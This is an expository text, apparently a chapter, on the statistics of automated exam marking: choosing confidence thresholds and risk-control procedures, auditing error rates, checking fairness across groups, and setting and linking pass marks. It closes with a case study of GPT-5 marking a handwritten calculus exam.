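An examiner can see the effect of each threshold by ranking a sample of human-marked responses from least to most uncertain and accepting them in that order. Plotting the error rate among the accepted marks against coverage gives an error–coverage curve. The table shows five points on the curve for an invented sample of 1,000 marks. The total cost is based on an assumed cost of 1 per review and 20 per undetected error.

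| Coverage | Errors in the last 200 marks added | Error rate among all accepted marks | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | – | 1,000 |
| 20% | 1 (0.5%) | 0.5% | 820 |
| 40% | 3 (1.5%) | 1.0% | 680 |
| 60% | 8 (4%) | 2.0% | 640 |
| 80% | 28 (14%) | 5.0% | 1,000 |
| 100% | 60 (30%) | 10.0% | 2,000 |

An examiner with time for 200 reviews would choose 80% coverage, and one who wanted at most 2% of accepted marks to be wrong would choose 60%. Total cost is also lowest at 60%.

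The cost rule's 5% is a limit on each mark's chance of being wrong, which is different from a 5% error rate among all accepted marks. The cost rule therefore stops before the fourth group, where 14% of the marks are wrong. A 5% target for the average would accept that whole group, because the safer marks before it bring the average down. The total cost would then be 1,000 units, the same as having people mark everything.

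How much an examiner has to refer depends on both the marker's accuracy and the quality of the ranking. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the minimum for a marker with an overall error rate μ and a target α below it:

minimum referral rate = (μ − α) / (1 − α)

This is the share the examiner would refer if every referred mark were wrong. For the invented sample and a 5% target, it is 0.05 / 0.95, or 5.3%, while the actual ranking requires about 20%. The gap can be far larger. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B marked 79.1% of the science answers in SciEntsBank correctly. With a perfect ranking, referring 17% of its marks would have brought the error rate down to 5%, but with the model's stated confidence, the examiner would have had to refer 88.5%. A 10% target would still have required referring about 80%.

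Some studies choose the operating point with a formula that doesn't consider how harmful each kind of error is. *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* describes a system that maximizes Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. When the index is used to detect wrong marks, it is highest if the examiner refers every mark whose chance of being wrong exceeds the marker's overall error rate. The examiner therefore accepts more risk on each mark when the marker is worse, with a limit of 10% for a marker that is wrong 10% of the time and 25% for one that is wrong 25% of the time.

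### Testing the threshold on other marks

In *Balancing Cost and Quality*, an early study of sharing short-answer marking between software and people, Funayama, Sato and colleagues (2022) aimed to reach a target quality at the lowest marking cost. They set the threshold on a separate development set. Testing it on the marks used to choose it would make it look better than it is, because the search favors thresholds that happen to do well on those marks.

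Suppose an examiner tries ten filters, each on its own sample of 100 accepted marks, and the true error rate among the marks each filter accepts is 6%. Any one filter has a 14% chance of showing an error rate of 3% or less. There is a 79% chance that at least one of the ten will, and the examiner will pick a filter that does. Neighboring thresholds tested on a single sample share most of their marks, so the effect is usually weaker there, but still present.

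In the main results for cascades of small and large models, Burleigh chose the thresholds using the same 2,100 decisions used to evaluate them. To check how much this affected the results, Burleigh divided the decisions into five parts, chose the threshold on four, measured kappa on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test. For the Claude pair, kappa was 0.802 on the original data and averaged 0.804 on the held-out parts. For the GPT and Gemini pairs, the two figures differed by only 0.001.

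Chance could have had little effect on this result, because Burleigh tuned a single number on a large sample. Claude Haiku had also given only 13 different confidence values, so most of the 99 thresholds tried were duplicates. An examiner who tuned a separate threshold for each of 60 rubric items, using a few dozen marks per item, should expect a larger drop. The held-out decisions came from the same four mathematics questions as the rest, so the check doesn't show how well the threshold would work on a new question.

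Held-out data removes the bias from an estimate but leaves the sampling error. The Claude cascade's kappa was within Burleigh's tolerance of the large model's, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from a loss of 0.039 to a gain of 0.005. Any threshold set exactly where the observed error rate meets the target has a similar problem. According to *Towards Trustworthy AutoGrading of Short, Multi-lingual, Multi-type Answers* (2022), the real accuracy then has about a 50% chance of falling short of the target, and a teacher can reduce that risk by requiring more accuracy than necessary. A confidence bound can be used to calculate how much extra accuracy to require.

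### What an audit can guarantee

Once a threshold is in place, the examiner can draw a random sample of accepted marks, have people re-mark them and count the errors. The upper confidence bound is the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with the count. For a sample of n marks with no errors, the 95% bound is the rate p at which a clean sample would turn up 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

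If an audit of 300 marks finds no errors, the upper bound on the error rate, p, is still 0.99%. When no errors are found, 3 / n approximates this bound, where n is the number of marks audited. One error among the 300 raises the bound to 1.6%, and three raise it to 2.6%, although the observed rate is then 1%.

A 1% error rate per mark is high for a long exam. The 2025 rubric for the ETH thermodynamics exam had 85 items, so if the examiner accepted every mark, that rate would mean 0.85 expected errors per candidate. If errors were independent, 57% of candidates would have at least one. Showing that there is no more than one error per ten candidates would require auditing about 2,550 marks and finding no errors.

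The calculation assumes that the audited marks are independent draws from all the accepted ones. A sample of 300 marks from five scripts would be much weaker evidence, because one student's illegible handwriting can cause errors in many marks at once. The audit also has to use marks that were not used to choose the threshold.

### Risk control

Risk-control methods build the bound into the choice of threshold. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, use a procedure that an examiner could follow like this:

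1. Choose a target error rate, such as 5%, and an acceptable chance of missing it, such as 5%.
2. Have people mark a random sample of responses, and record the software's mark and uncertainty for each.
3. Start with a strict threshold and calculate the upper bound on the error rate among the marks it accepts.
4. If the bound is below the target, loosen the threshold a little and repeat. Stop at the first failure and keep the last threshold that passed.

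Testing many thresholds normally requires a correction, because a bad one may pass by luck. Testing them in a fixed order and stopping at the first failure makes the correction unnecessary. The procedure can choose a bad threshold only if the first bad one it tests passes, and the chance of that is at most 5%. To have a chance of passing, the starting threshold must accept at least 59 marks for a target error rate of 5%, or at least 299 for a target of 1%.

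On the invented sample of 1,000 marks, the bound is 3.2% at 60% coverage and 6.5% at 80%. With a 5% target, the procedure would reject 80% coverage, even though the observed error rate there is exactly 5%.

Jung and colleagues tested the method on judgments about which of two summaries was better. They aimed for 90% agreement with people, allowed a 10% chance of missing the target, and repeated the experiment with 1,000 random splits of the data. When they chose the threshold for GPT-4 from the observed error rate alone, it met the target in 47.5% of runs, close to the even odds described above. The method with the bound met the target in 90.8% of runs. Coverage was 57.7% without the bound and 55.7% with it, so the guarantee seems to have reduced coverage only slightly. However, the method with the bound also used a cascade of three models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of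 the bound.

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, extend the idea to two thresholds. Their software judges whether an answer to a factual question is correct, searches the web if it is uncertain, and refers the answer to a person if it is still uncertain. An exam could use a second, stronger marker instead of the web search. Pairs of thresholds have no natural order from strict to loose, so Badshah and colleagues search them all and report a conservative version that corrects for the number tried. With 100 pairs, the correction requires a 99.95% bound for each pair instead of a 95% one, which raises the upper limit on the error rate after 300 marks without an error from 1.0% to 2.5%.

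*Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) describes other methods with a weaker guarantee, which control only the expected share of errors. This is an average over many repetitions, so the share in a single exam could still be higher. The high-probability guarantee is therefore more useful for a high-stakes exam held once.

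Like conformal prediction, all these methods need a sample that resembles the marks they will be used on. Kotte tested language models that extracted information and answered questions, using thresholds set on a different dataset. When the model's error rate on the new dataset was above the target, the accepted outputs missed the target in 14 of 16 cases. If no threshold passes, *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* advises against using the system unsupervised and rules out relaxing the threshold after seeing the test errors.

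### Why R² is a poor target

The ETH studies evaluated their filters by the R² between the automated and human subtotals for the accepted work. Kortemeyer explains that a high R² can be misleading because candidates can have different numbers of accepted marks. If one candidate has 15 accepted marks after filtering and another has 50, both the software and the teaching assistants have more chances to award points to the second, so the automated and human subtotals rise together whether or not the individual marks agree.

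Under rule P, every accepted mark is full credit. Suppose the assistants would have given credit for exactly half of each candidate's accepted one-point items:

| Candidate | Accepted items | Automated subtotal | Human subtotal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| B | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| C | 40 | 40 | 20 |

The points lie on a straight line, so R² is 1, yet half the accepted marks are wrong. In this example, the slope of 2 reveals the problem. R² can also be high when the pattern is less regular. If the number of accepted items varied evenly between 10 and 50 and each award had an independent 50% chance of being right, R² would still be about 0.82.

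Errors can also cancel. If the assistants credit only the first two of four items and the software credits only the last two, both award two points even though they disagree on every item.

For the 2025 filter, the slope and offset are more informative than the R² of 0.91 at 50% coverage. Because all the accepted marks were full credit, any amount by which the automated subtotal exceeded the human one was credit the assistants hadn't given. On the published regression line, a human subtotal of 20 corresponds to an automated subtotal of about 24.2, so roughly one in six accepted points was undeserved by the assistants' standard.

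The error rate among accepted marks, with its upper bound, is a better target. An examiner should calculate it separately for marks that give credit and marks that deny credit, since a low overall rate can hide many wrong denials. Comparing the error rate with the rate after referring the same number of marks at random shows whether the filter finds errors better than chance.

To measure the effect on candidates, the examiner can combine the accepted automated marks with human marks for the rest and compare each final score with a fully human one. Every candidate's score then has the same maximum, which avoids the problem of unequal subtotals. The average difference shows leniency or severity, and the share of candidates whose scores differ by more than, say, one point shows how often errors add up. Summing the absolute differences across items shows how much disagreement there is, including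 any that cancels out in the total scores.

### One threshold, different groups

An error rate for the whole exam can also hide differences between groups of candidates. In this invented example, both groups face the same acceptance threshold:

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Referred to a human | 800 (10%) | 800 (40%) | 1,600 (16%) |
| Accepted | 7,200 | 1,200 | 8,400 |
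| Wrong among accepted | 144 (2%) | 108 (9%) | 252 (3%) |

The exam as a whole comfortably meets a 5% target, but group B doesn't, even though people already mark four times as large a share of its work.

A stricter threshold may widen such a gap. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) studied models that classified photographs, X-rays and text. For a model that judged whether one sentence follows from another, they raised the confidence threshold until it answered only half the cases. Accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst-served group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst, widening the gap from 12 points to 20. When a model classified hair color in photographs, accuracy in the worst-served group fell as the threshold rose.

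This happens when a model relies on a shortcut that fails for one group. The model makes its mistakes on that group with high confidence, so a stricter threshold mostly removes correct answers with low confidence. An automated marker that treated fluent English as a sign of correct physics could make the same kind of mistake with second-language writers. Jones and colleagues found that the problem largely disappeared in models trained to be about equally accurate for every group before any filtering.

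Differences in referral rates are harder to interpret. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) tested models that predict whether a student will answer a mathematics question correctly. At one threshold, the models declined to predict for 19–22% of cases in every gender group, but for 15–18% in school years 5–8 and 22–29% in years 9–11. The study attributes the difference between years to older students getting harder questions. Group size may also affect referral rates. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) argues that models using confidence thresholds abstain most often on the smallest subgroups.

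Gui notes that research on subgroups has mostly compared average scores rather than precision. In an ETS study of automated marking described by The Hechinger Report, GPT-4o scored 13,121 essays on a scale from 1 to 6 and averaged 2.8, against 3.7 for human raters. Asian American students lost a further quarter of a point, which correcting for overall severity would not remove. But even a group whose average is right can have more marks that are too high or too low.

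How a system uses the automated mark can limit the damage from bias. On an earlier version of the GRE, an American test for graduate admissions, the e-rater program gave some demographic groups different average essay scores than human markers did. ETS (2018) found that this had no adverse effect on final scores when e-rater only checked a human score and large discrepancies triggered further review. Attali, Williamson and colleagues (2014), in *A Study of the Use of the e-rater Scoring Engine*, deliberately biased the program to imitate training on a less able group. The need for further human marking rose by 5% to 8%, but agreement on the overall writing score went up. Bias in the software mainly creates extra work when the software only checks a human score, but it directly affects the score when the software's mark stands alone.

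Texas uses software as the main marker for written answers on its state tests, and people review a quarter of the scores. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* found that the software did badly on the responses it had referred for low confidence, as expected if the threshold works. That finding doesn't show whether the system is fair to bilingual children and English learners, a question raised in EdSurge's *Is It Fair and Accurate for AI to Grade Standardized Tests?* (2024). These students make up about 20% of the state's public school students, and for them the most important figure is the error rate among the responses that no person read.

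*Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) recommends comparing human and automated marks within each group, using average scores and quadratic weighted kappa. It also suggests testing for differential item functioning, which occurs when candidates of equal ability but from different groups have different chances of success on an item. Running the test on both human and automated marks shows whether the software has added a difference between groups.

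These checks need enough marks from each group. A random audit of 300 accepted marks from the invented exam would include only about 43 from group B. Even if all 43 were right, the upper bound on that group's error rate would be 6.7%, too high to confirm a 5% target. The examiner would have to sample group B separately.

If a group fails its audit, the examiner could give it its own stricter threshold. This keeps the number of reviews down, but it requires data on group membership and treats identical scripts differently, which may be unlawful. *Classification with abstention but without disparities* (Schreuder and Chzhen, 2021) describes a way to build fairness constraints into the decision to abstain, using data without correct answers. An examiner could therefore apply the method without reference marks, but would still need them to measure how often each group's accepted marks were wrong.

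A common threshold with separate audits is easier to defend. The examiner tightens it for everyone until each group's bound is below the target, and accepts that some groups will have more of their work read by people. Unequal referral rates do less harm than unequal error rates. If tightening the threshold doesn't lower a group's error rate, as with the hair-color photographs, people should mark every candidate's answers to the items where the errors occur.

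## Pass marks and grade boundaries when marks are uncertain

A wrong mark changes a candidate's result only if it moves the total across a grade boundary. The harm an automated marker does therefore depends on where people set the boundary and how many candidates score close to it.

### How people set a pass mark

University staff often choose a pass mark themselves, as they did at ETH, but large testing programs usually ask a panel. Zieky and Perie, in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, recommend 10 to 15 judges, who work from a written description of what a passing candidate should know and be able to do. The judges picture a borderline candidate, whose skills are right on the line between passing and failing, and estimate how that person would do.

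In Angoff's method, which dates from 1971, they do this question by question:

1. Each judge estimates the probability that a borderline candidate would answer the question correctly. Judges who find this hard can imagine 100 such candidates and estimate how many would succeed.
2. Where estimates differ widely, a judge with a high estimate and one with a low estimate explain their reasons, and everyone may revise.
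3. Each judge's probabilities add up to that judge's pass mark.
4. The organizers combine the judges' pass marks, for example by taking the mean or the median.

If a judge gives the four rubric items of the reactor question probabilities of 0.4, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2, that question adds 2.1 points to the judge's pass mark. For items with partial credit, the judges estimate the borderline candidate's average points instead.

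The Bookmark method, from the mid-1990s, needs a fitted IRT model:

1. The organizers arrange the questions from easiest to hardest. A question worth three points appears three times, at the difficulty of earning one, two and three points.
2. Each judge reads through the booklet and places a bookmark at the first question that a borderline candidate would be unlikely to get right. "Likely" means a probability of at least 67%.
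3. The judges discuss their bookmarks, usually look at data on the effects of different placements, and revise.
4. An analyst converts each bookmark into a score, and the pass mark is typically the median.

The 67% is a convention, but the choice affects the pass mark. Under the 2PL, a candidate has a two-in-three chance of success at an ability of b + ln 2 / a. For the energy balance, with a = 1.2 and b = 0.5, that is 1.08, while an even chance requires only 0.5. The method is also affected by errors in the marks used to estimate difficulty. If a faulty rubric makes the software refuse deserved credit, the item moves towards the back of the booklet and may raise the pass mark. Angoff's method needs no such data, but Zieky and Perie think its hypothetical judgments need to be checked against the scores of real candidates.

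They also insist that there is no "true" pass mark that even a perfect panel could find. Another panel would probably choose a different mark, and policymakers may then adjust the panel's choice. For example, each US state or licensing body sets its own passing requirement for the Performance Assessment for School Leaders, according to ETS. Measurement can show how many candidates a pass mark would fail and how many of those results would be wrong, but it takes a value judgement to decide whether it is worse to pass someone who should fail or to fail someone who should pass.

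### Precision at the boundary

A test can be precise on average and still be imprecise where people make decisions. Under the 2PL, the standard error of an ability estimate depends on the ability itself:

SE(θ) = 1 / √Σ a²p(1 − p)

The sum adds up the information that each item provides. Suppose an exam has 60 items, all with a = 1.2 and the same difficulty. A candidate with a 50% chance of answering each item correctly has a standard error of 0.22. For a stronger candidate, with a 90% chance on each item, it is 0.36.

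The error in raw points is larger for the first candidate, at 3.9 against 2.3, which is consistent with the earlier point that it peaks around the middle of the range. But that candidate's expected score also rises much faster with ability, by 18 points per unit instead of 6.5. Dividing each candidate's error in points by this rate gives the two standard errors.

The exam should be most precise at the boundary. A candidate with 50 points out of 65 passes even if the score is five points too high, but a single point can decide the result for a candidate with 26. Items whose difficulty is close to the ability needed to pass provide the most information at the boundary, so errors in marking them affect the decision most.

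The formula assumes that every mark is correct. The automated marker from the earlier examples, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, would provide half as much information as a perfect marker on an item with p = 0.5. The 60 items would then provide about as much information as 30 perfectly marked ones, and the standard error would rise from 0.22 to 0.31. For a candidate whose estimated ability is 0.3 above the boundary, the chance that their true ability is below it would rise from 8% to 16%.

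### One candidate above the line and one below

The same calculation can be done in points, using the pass mark of 26 and an SEM of 3. Here, a candidate's true score is the average they would get from careful human marking, so a candidate with a true score of 28 deserves to pass. If errors follow a bell curve, this candidate fails whenever the error is below −2, which happens about 25% of the time.

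If software marks the exam and adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 2, the total error has a standard deviation of √(9 + 4) = 3.6, because variances add. The chance of failing rises from 25% to 29%, so perfect marking would remove only four percentage points of the risk.

A constant leniency of 1.8 points has a different effect. The table also includes a second candidate, who has a true score of 25 and deserves to fail. All the marker's independent error is assumed to vary between runs, which is the best case for averaging.

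| Marking | True score 28, chance of failing | True score 25, chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| No marker error | 25% | 37% |
| Marker error, one run | 29% | 39% |
| Marker error, average of ten runs | 26% | 37% |
| Same error plus leniency, one run | 15% | 59% |
| Same error plus leniency, average of ten runs | 11% | 60% |

Leniency helps the candidate who deserves to pass, but it also makes the weaker candidate more likely to pass than fail. Averaging slightly increases the weaker candidate's chance of passing, because the average tends to fall closer to 26.8.

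Suppose the human scores of 250 candidates follow a bell curve with a mean of 36 and a standard deviation of 10. About 40 would fail under human marking. Adding 1.8 points to every score would reduce that to about 30, so a quarter of the fails would become passes.

### Classification accuracy and consistency

Lee (2008), in *Classification Consistency and Accuracy for Complex Assessments Using Item Response Theory*, defines two measures of how good such decisions are. Classification accuracy is the probability that a candidate's result matches the category their true score belongs in. Classification consistency is the probability that the candidate would get the same result on two equivalent tests. If the chance of passing is P, consistency is

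P² + (1 − P)²

Without marker error, classification accuracy for the candidate with a true score of 28 is 75%, and consistency is 0.75² + 0.25², or about 62%. The software's independent error lowers these to 71% and 59%.

For a whole exam, an analyst averages these probabilities over all candidates. Three methods do this with data from a single sitting, each modelling the error differently.

The method that Livingston and Lewis published in 1995 uses classical test theory. Young and Yoon (1998), in *Estimating the Consistency and Accuracy of Classifications in a Standards-Referenced Assessment*, applied it to a test that wasn't purely multiple-choice. The analyst replaces the real exam with an imaginary one made up of n equally difficult right-or-wrong questions, where

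n = ((mean − minimum) × (maximum − mean) − reliability × variance) / (variance × (1 − reliability))

For a 65-point exam with a mean of 36, a variance of 100 and a reliability of 0.91, n is about 106. The analyst then estimates the distribution of true scores with a curve from the beta family, and uses the binomial distribution to calculate how often a candidate with each true score would pass.

Rudner's method works on the ability scale. It places a bell curve around each candidate's estimated ability, with the standard error as its width, and measures the area on the wrong side of the boundary. The 8% and 16% above come from this calculation.

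Lee's method calculates the probability of each possible total score in points, adding one item at a time. If the probability of a correct answer to the first item is 0.28, the candidate has 0 points with probability 0.72 and 1 point with probability 0.28. Adding an item with a probability of 0.77 gives 0 points with probability 0.72 × 0.23 = 0.17, 1 point with 0.62 and 2 points with 0.22. After the last item, the chance of passing is the sum of the probabilities of all scores at or above the pass mark.

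On a mathematics test taken by 500 students, Lee's IRT method gave a classification accuracy of 0.91 to 0.92, depending on the IRT model, and Livingston and Lewis's classical method gave 0.90. Classification consistency was about 0.88 with Lee's method and 0.86 with the classical one. The IRT figures are higher because they are calculated as if a repeated test would have items with exactly the same properties, while the classical method allows the items to vary. The lower, classical estimate is therefore better for an examiner who wants to know how a candidate would have done on a different set of questions.

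The choice of scale can also change who passes. Lathrop (2015), in *Practical Issues in Estimating Classification Accuracy and Consistency with R Package cacIRT*, applied the Rudner and Lee methods, which use different scales, to a 46-item test taken by more than 2,800 students. The estimated classification accuracy was nearly identical, at 87.9% and 87.5%, but 192 students would pass on one scale and fail on the other.

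An average over all candidates can also look reassuring because most candidates are far from the boundary. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 candidates deserve to fail, and the exam fails 40 of them along with 19 others. Its accuracy is 97%, but about a third of the fails are wrong. *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components*, a study of German medical exams, found that candidates who should fail are hard to identify when a test has a low failure rate, even if its overall reliability is acceptable. Cizek, Bunch and Koons (2004), in *Module 22 Standard setting II Contemporary Methods*, quote professional standards under which testing programs should report the standard error near each boundary as well as the consistency of decisions.

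None of the three methods can detect leniency from the automated marks alone. Lee's calculations used the same boundary for observed and true scores, but the formulas allow a different boundary for each. An examiner who knows that the software marks 1.8 points too high could enter 26 as the observed boundary and 27.8 as the true one, and the estimated accuracy would then include the effect of the leniency.

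### Agreement and decisions in French certification

The *Test de connaissance du français* (TCF) is a French test with versions for naturalization, residence and immigration to Canada. In *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification*, Wilkens, Cardon and colleagues (2026) trained eight types of model to place TCF essays on the six-level European scale from A1 to C2. They tested the best types on 961 essays, each rated by at least nine people.

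| | Quadratic weighted kappa | Exact level | Within one level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.92 | 67% | 99% |
| First human rater | 0.88 | 59% | 96% |
| Second human rater | 0.89 | 65% | 96% |

The model beat two randomly chosen human raters on every measure, but it still put a third of the essays at the wrong level. Its kappa was still 0.92 because the measure penalizes an error of one level only lightly. For someone who needs B2, one level can decide the outcome. In the TCF, two people rate each essay, and a third is called in only if their ratings differ by more than one level. A similar rule for comparing a person's rating with a program's would miss most of these errors.

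On a larger set of 27,683 essays, the model also tended to overrate work at B2 and below and underrate work at C1 and C2, and it put about 56% of C2 essays at C1. Subtracting a constant from every score would make the errors at C1 and C2 worse. The human marks may explain some of these errors. Most essays in the larger set had only two ratings, and the model did much better at C2 on the essays that many people had rated.

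Some rare errors were severe. One candidate typed "è" in place of nearly every "e", perhaps because of a keyboard problem. Human raters placed the essay at B1 or B2, but the model placed it at A1.

This is stronger evidence about decisions than an agreement statistic alone, but it concerns single essays. A candidate's level depends on three writing tasks, and Wilkens and colleagues didn't count how many candidates' levels would change. They describe an established framework that recommends testing this by replacing human marks with automated ones and comparing the final results.

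The same framework limits the average difference between automated and human scores to 0.15 standard deviations. In the thermodynamics example, a leniency of 1.8 points is 0.18 standard deviations, which exceeds the limit. A leniency of 1.5 points would be allowed, but it would still turn about eight of the 40 fails into passes.

### Linking automated scores to human ones

An Angoff panel estimates how many points a borderline candidate would deserve, so its pass mark applies to careful human marking. When Kortemeyer re-marked the ETH exam with GPT-6 Astra in 2026, a score of 26 from the teaching assistants corresponded to about 27.8 from the model. Keeping the pass mark at 26 for the model's scores would therefore unintentionally lower the standard.

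Linking finds the automated score that corresponds to a given human score. A simple version has four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of scripts from the exam and have people mark them in full, without seeing the automated marks.
2. Mark the same scripts with the exact software version, prompt and rubric that will mark the rest.
3. Calculate the mean and standard deviation of both sets of scores, and convert the pass mark.
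4. Check the conversion on other scripts, especially ones that score near the boundary.

Linear linking converts a human score x like this:

automated score = automated mean + (automated SD / human SD) × (x − human mean)

Suppose human scores have a mean of 36 and a standard deviation of 10, and automated scores have a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 8. A pass mark of 26 on the human scale becomes 40 + 0.8 × (26 − 36) = 32 on the automated scale. Adding the average difference of 4 points would give 30.

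Correcting for marking errors can raise one grade boundary and lower another. The marker with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 gives weak candidates too many points and strong ones too few. On a 60-item exam, the examiner would have to raise a pass mark of 24 by 4.8 points and lower a top-grade boundary of 50 by 3.

The link has its own sampling error. If the two scores for a script differ by a constant plus random variation of 2 points, a sample of 100 scripts estimates the constant to within about 0.4 points. Linking also can't correct a poor ranking of candidates. If the assistants who marked the sample were strict, the converted pass mark will be strict too.

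When the model version changes, the new version's marks need to be linked to earlier marks again. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) studies trend scoring, in which current markers re-mark responses from an earlier occasion to show whether marking has become stricter or more lenient. An examiner can likewise have a new model re-mark last year's scripts. This separates a change in the marker from a change in the students, but it doesn't show how the marker will handle this year's questions.

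Setting the boundary directly on the automated scale avoids the conversion. In the contrasting-groups method, judges read whole scripts without seeing any scores and decide whether each candidate is qualified. The examiner then finds the automated score at which half the candidates were judged qualified. Zieky and Perie prefer this approach when judges can see candidates' actual work, and suggest using at least 100 qualified and 100 unqualified candidates. A university course may have fewer than 100 fails.

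### Reviewing scripts near the boundary

Once the boundary is on the right scale, an examiner can concentrate human marking on responses near it. In targeted double scoring, a response gets a second rating only if the first falls within a critical range near the pass mark. *Evaluating Targeted Double Scoring for the Performance Assessment for School Leaders* (Miao, Sinharay and colleagues, 2023) found the ranges used in that licensing assessment effective.

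With automated marking, the natural approach is for people to re-mark everything within a band around the pass mark. The band's width should depend on the automated marker's error, since re-marking can't remove the other sources of error. If the marker's independent error has a standard deviation of 2 and the examiner has corrected for leniency, a band of four points on either side of 26 is reasonable. At the band's edges, human marking would change only about 2% to 4% of results. In the class of 250, about 48 candidates would fall within the band.

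Without the correction for leniency, the band of automated scores from 22 to 30 would correspond to human scores from 20.2 to 28.2. It would therefore protect candidates well below the pass mark better than those just above it.

Examiners should also decide beforehand how the second mark counts. Keeping the higher of two equally accurate scores, each with an error of 2 points, adds 1.1 points on average, which makes marking more lenient for candidates inside the band. Re-marking only the fails has a similar effect, because it can turn a fail into a pass but never correct a false pass. A testing program may want this leniency, but it should choose it deliberately.

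Some tests don't need to sort every result into pass or fail. Smarter Balanced's *Chapter 2 Reliability, Precision, and Errors of Measurement* describes short school tests that report students as below, near or above the standard. On an exam that has to end in a pass or a fail, a person can read the scripts that fall in the "near" group.

### Reviewing until the result is safe

Re-marking whole scripts can waste effort when only a few marks are doubtful. An examiner can instead review one mark at a time and stop when further review is unlikely to change the result.

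Suppose a candidate has 27 points, one more than the pass mark. Four credited one-point items have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 of being wrong, and all the other marks are certain. The candidate should fail if at least two of the four credits are wrong, and the probability of that is 14%. The examiner has set a limit of 5% on the probability of a wrong pass, so a teaching assistant checks the most doubtful item. If the credit was right, the probability drops to 4.6% and the review stops. If it was wrong, the candidate has 26 points and the probability rises to 35%, so the review continues.

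These calculations assume calibrated probabilities and independent errors. A bad transcript could make all four credits wrong together, and the true risk would then be higher than calculated. The stopping rule must also treat passes and fails alike, because the procedure becomes lenient if the assistant stops as soon as a candidate reaches the pass mark but continues after every fail. Assistants should therefore mark the item without knowing the candidate's total or what result depends on it.

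### When one wrong result is worse than the other

Zieky and Perie show how the relative harm of the two errors affects the pass mark. If passing an unqualified candidate is twice as bad as failing a qualified one, the pass mark should be the score at which two-thirds of candidates are qualified. In general, a candidate should pass if

P(qualified) > cost of a false pass / (cost of a false pass + cost of a false fail)

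This resembles the cost rule for single marks, but it applies to the pass or fail result. Suppose "qualified" means a true score of at least 26, and human markers score the same class's scripts with an average of 36 and a reliability of 0.91. If a false pass and a false fail are equally bad, the best pass mark is 25.0, not 26, because a low observed score is more likely to include bad luck than good. The best pass mark rises to 26.4 if a false pass is twice as bad as a false fail, and falls to 23.7 if a false fail is twice as bad.

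Zieky and Perie say that in most academic settings, reasonable people disagree about which error is worse. An examiner can also leave the pass mark alone and extend the review band further on the side where the more harmful error occurs. *Targeted Double Scoring of Performance Tasks Using a Decision-Theoretic Approach* (Sinharay, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) uses loss functions, which assign a penalty to each kind of error, to decide which work gets a second rating.

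### Uncertain marks and decisive marks

The marks most likely to be wrong are often not the ones most likely to change a result. Suppose one candidate has 48 points, including a credit with a 40% chance of being wrong, and another has exactly 26 points, including a credit with a 10% chance of being wrong. Checking the first candidate's credit is more likely to correct a mark, but that candidate passes either way, while checking the second's has a 10% chance of turning a pass into a fail.

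In the invented sample used earlier for the error–coverage curve, reviewing the most uncertain 20% of marks found 60% of the errors. If that removes 60% of the variance of the marker's error, the chance of failing for the candidate with a true score of 28 drops from 29% to 27%. Re-marking every script within four points of the boundary takes about as many reviews and lowers the chance to about 25%, which is what it would be if the marker made no errors.

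For a single pass mark, reviewing near the boundary is the better use of time. Its advantage shrinks as the number of boundaries grows. If grade boundaries were eight points apart, reviewing everyone within four points of each boundary would cover every candidate between them. Concentrating review near the pass mark also leaves more errors in the scores of candidates who pass or fail comfortably, which matters if those scores count towards an average or a later selection decision.

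## A handwritten calculus exam and the assumptions it strained

The expected marks and standard errors in the earlier sections are right only if candidates answer questions the way the 2PL model assumes. Candidates often didn't on a calculus exam at ETH that GPT-5 marked in 2025, and Kortemeyer and colleagues' results show how this affected the filter.

### The exam and the results

The exam covered a year of mathematics for students of biology, chemistry and the health sciences. About two-thirds of it was multiple-choice. The rest consisted of five handwritten problem parts: a matrix determinant, a differential equation, an integral in polar coordinates (with a sketch), the flux through the edges of two rectangles, and an integral along a curve.

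GPT-5 marked one part at a time, using an image of the student's pages and an image of the rubric that the teaching assistants had used. The researchers scanned 349 exams and kept 342. They excluded five because the students had ignored the layout of the answer booklet entirely, and two because of mistyped exam numbers. The paper lists 19 rubric items in one place and 18 in another, but the difference doesn't affect its conclusions.

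The software gave an average of 7.89 points and the assistants 7.35. On the fitted line, GPT-5 was more generous than the assistants to candidates with fewer than 14 points and stricter with those with more. A few individual totals were far off.

| Acceptance threshold | Credit threshold | Coverage | Slope | Offset (points) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | None | 100% | 0.92 | 1.1 | 0.85 |
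| 0.3 | None | 81% | 1.02 | 0.0 | 0.89 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | about 30% | 1.03 | 0.4 | 0.95 |

Kortemeyer and colleagues considered the unfiltered marks adequate for low-stakes feedback but not for a high-stakes exam. They concluded that the software could handle only about 30% of the marking in practice, a smaller share than in their physics and chemistry studies.

Both thresholds changed between the last two rows, so the rise in R² to 0.95 can't be attributed to the 2PL alone. GPT-5 awarded whole points 92% of the time, so a credit threshold of 0.1 did little except send the assistants the answers it had refused credit. Even the strictest setting let some undeserved credit through. On the fitted line, a candidate who received 5 points from the assistants on the accepted marks would receive about 5.5 from the software, so nearly one in ten of the software's accepted points was undeserved by the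 assistants' standard.

### The same filter on a chemistry exam

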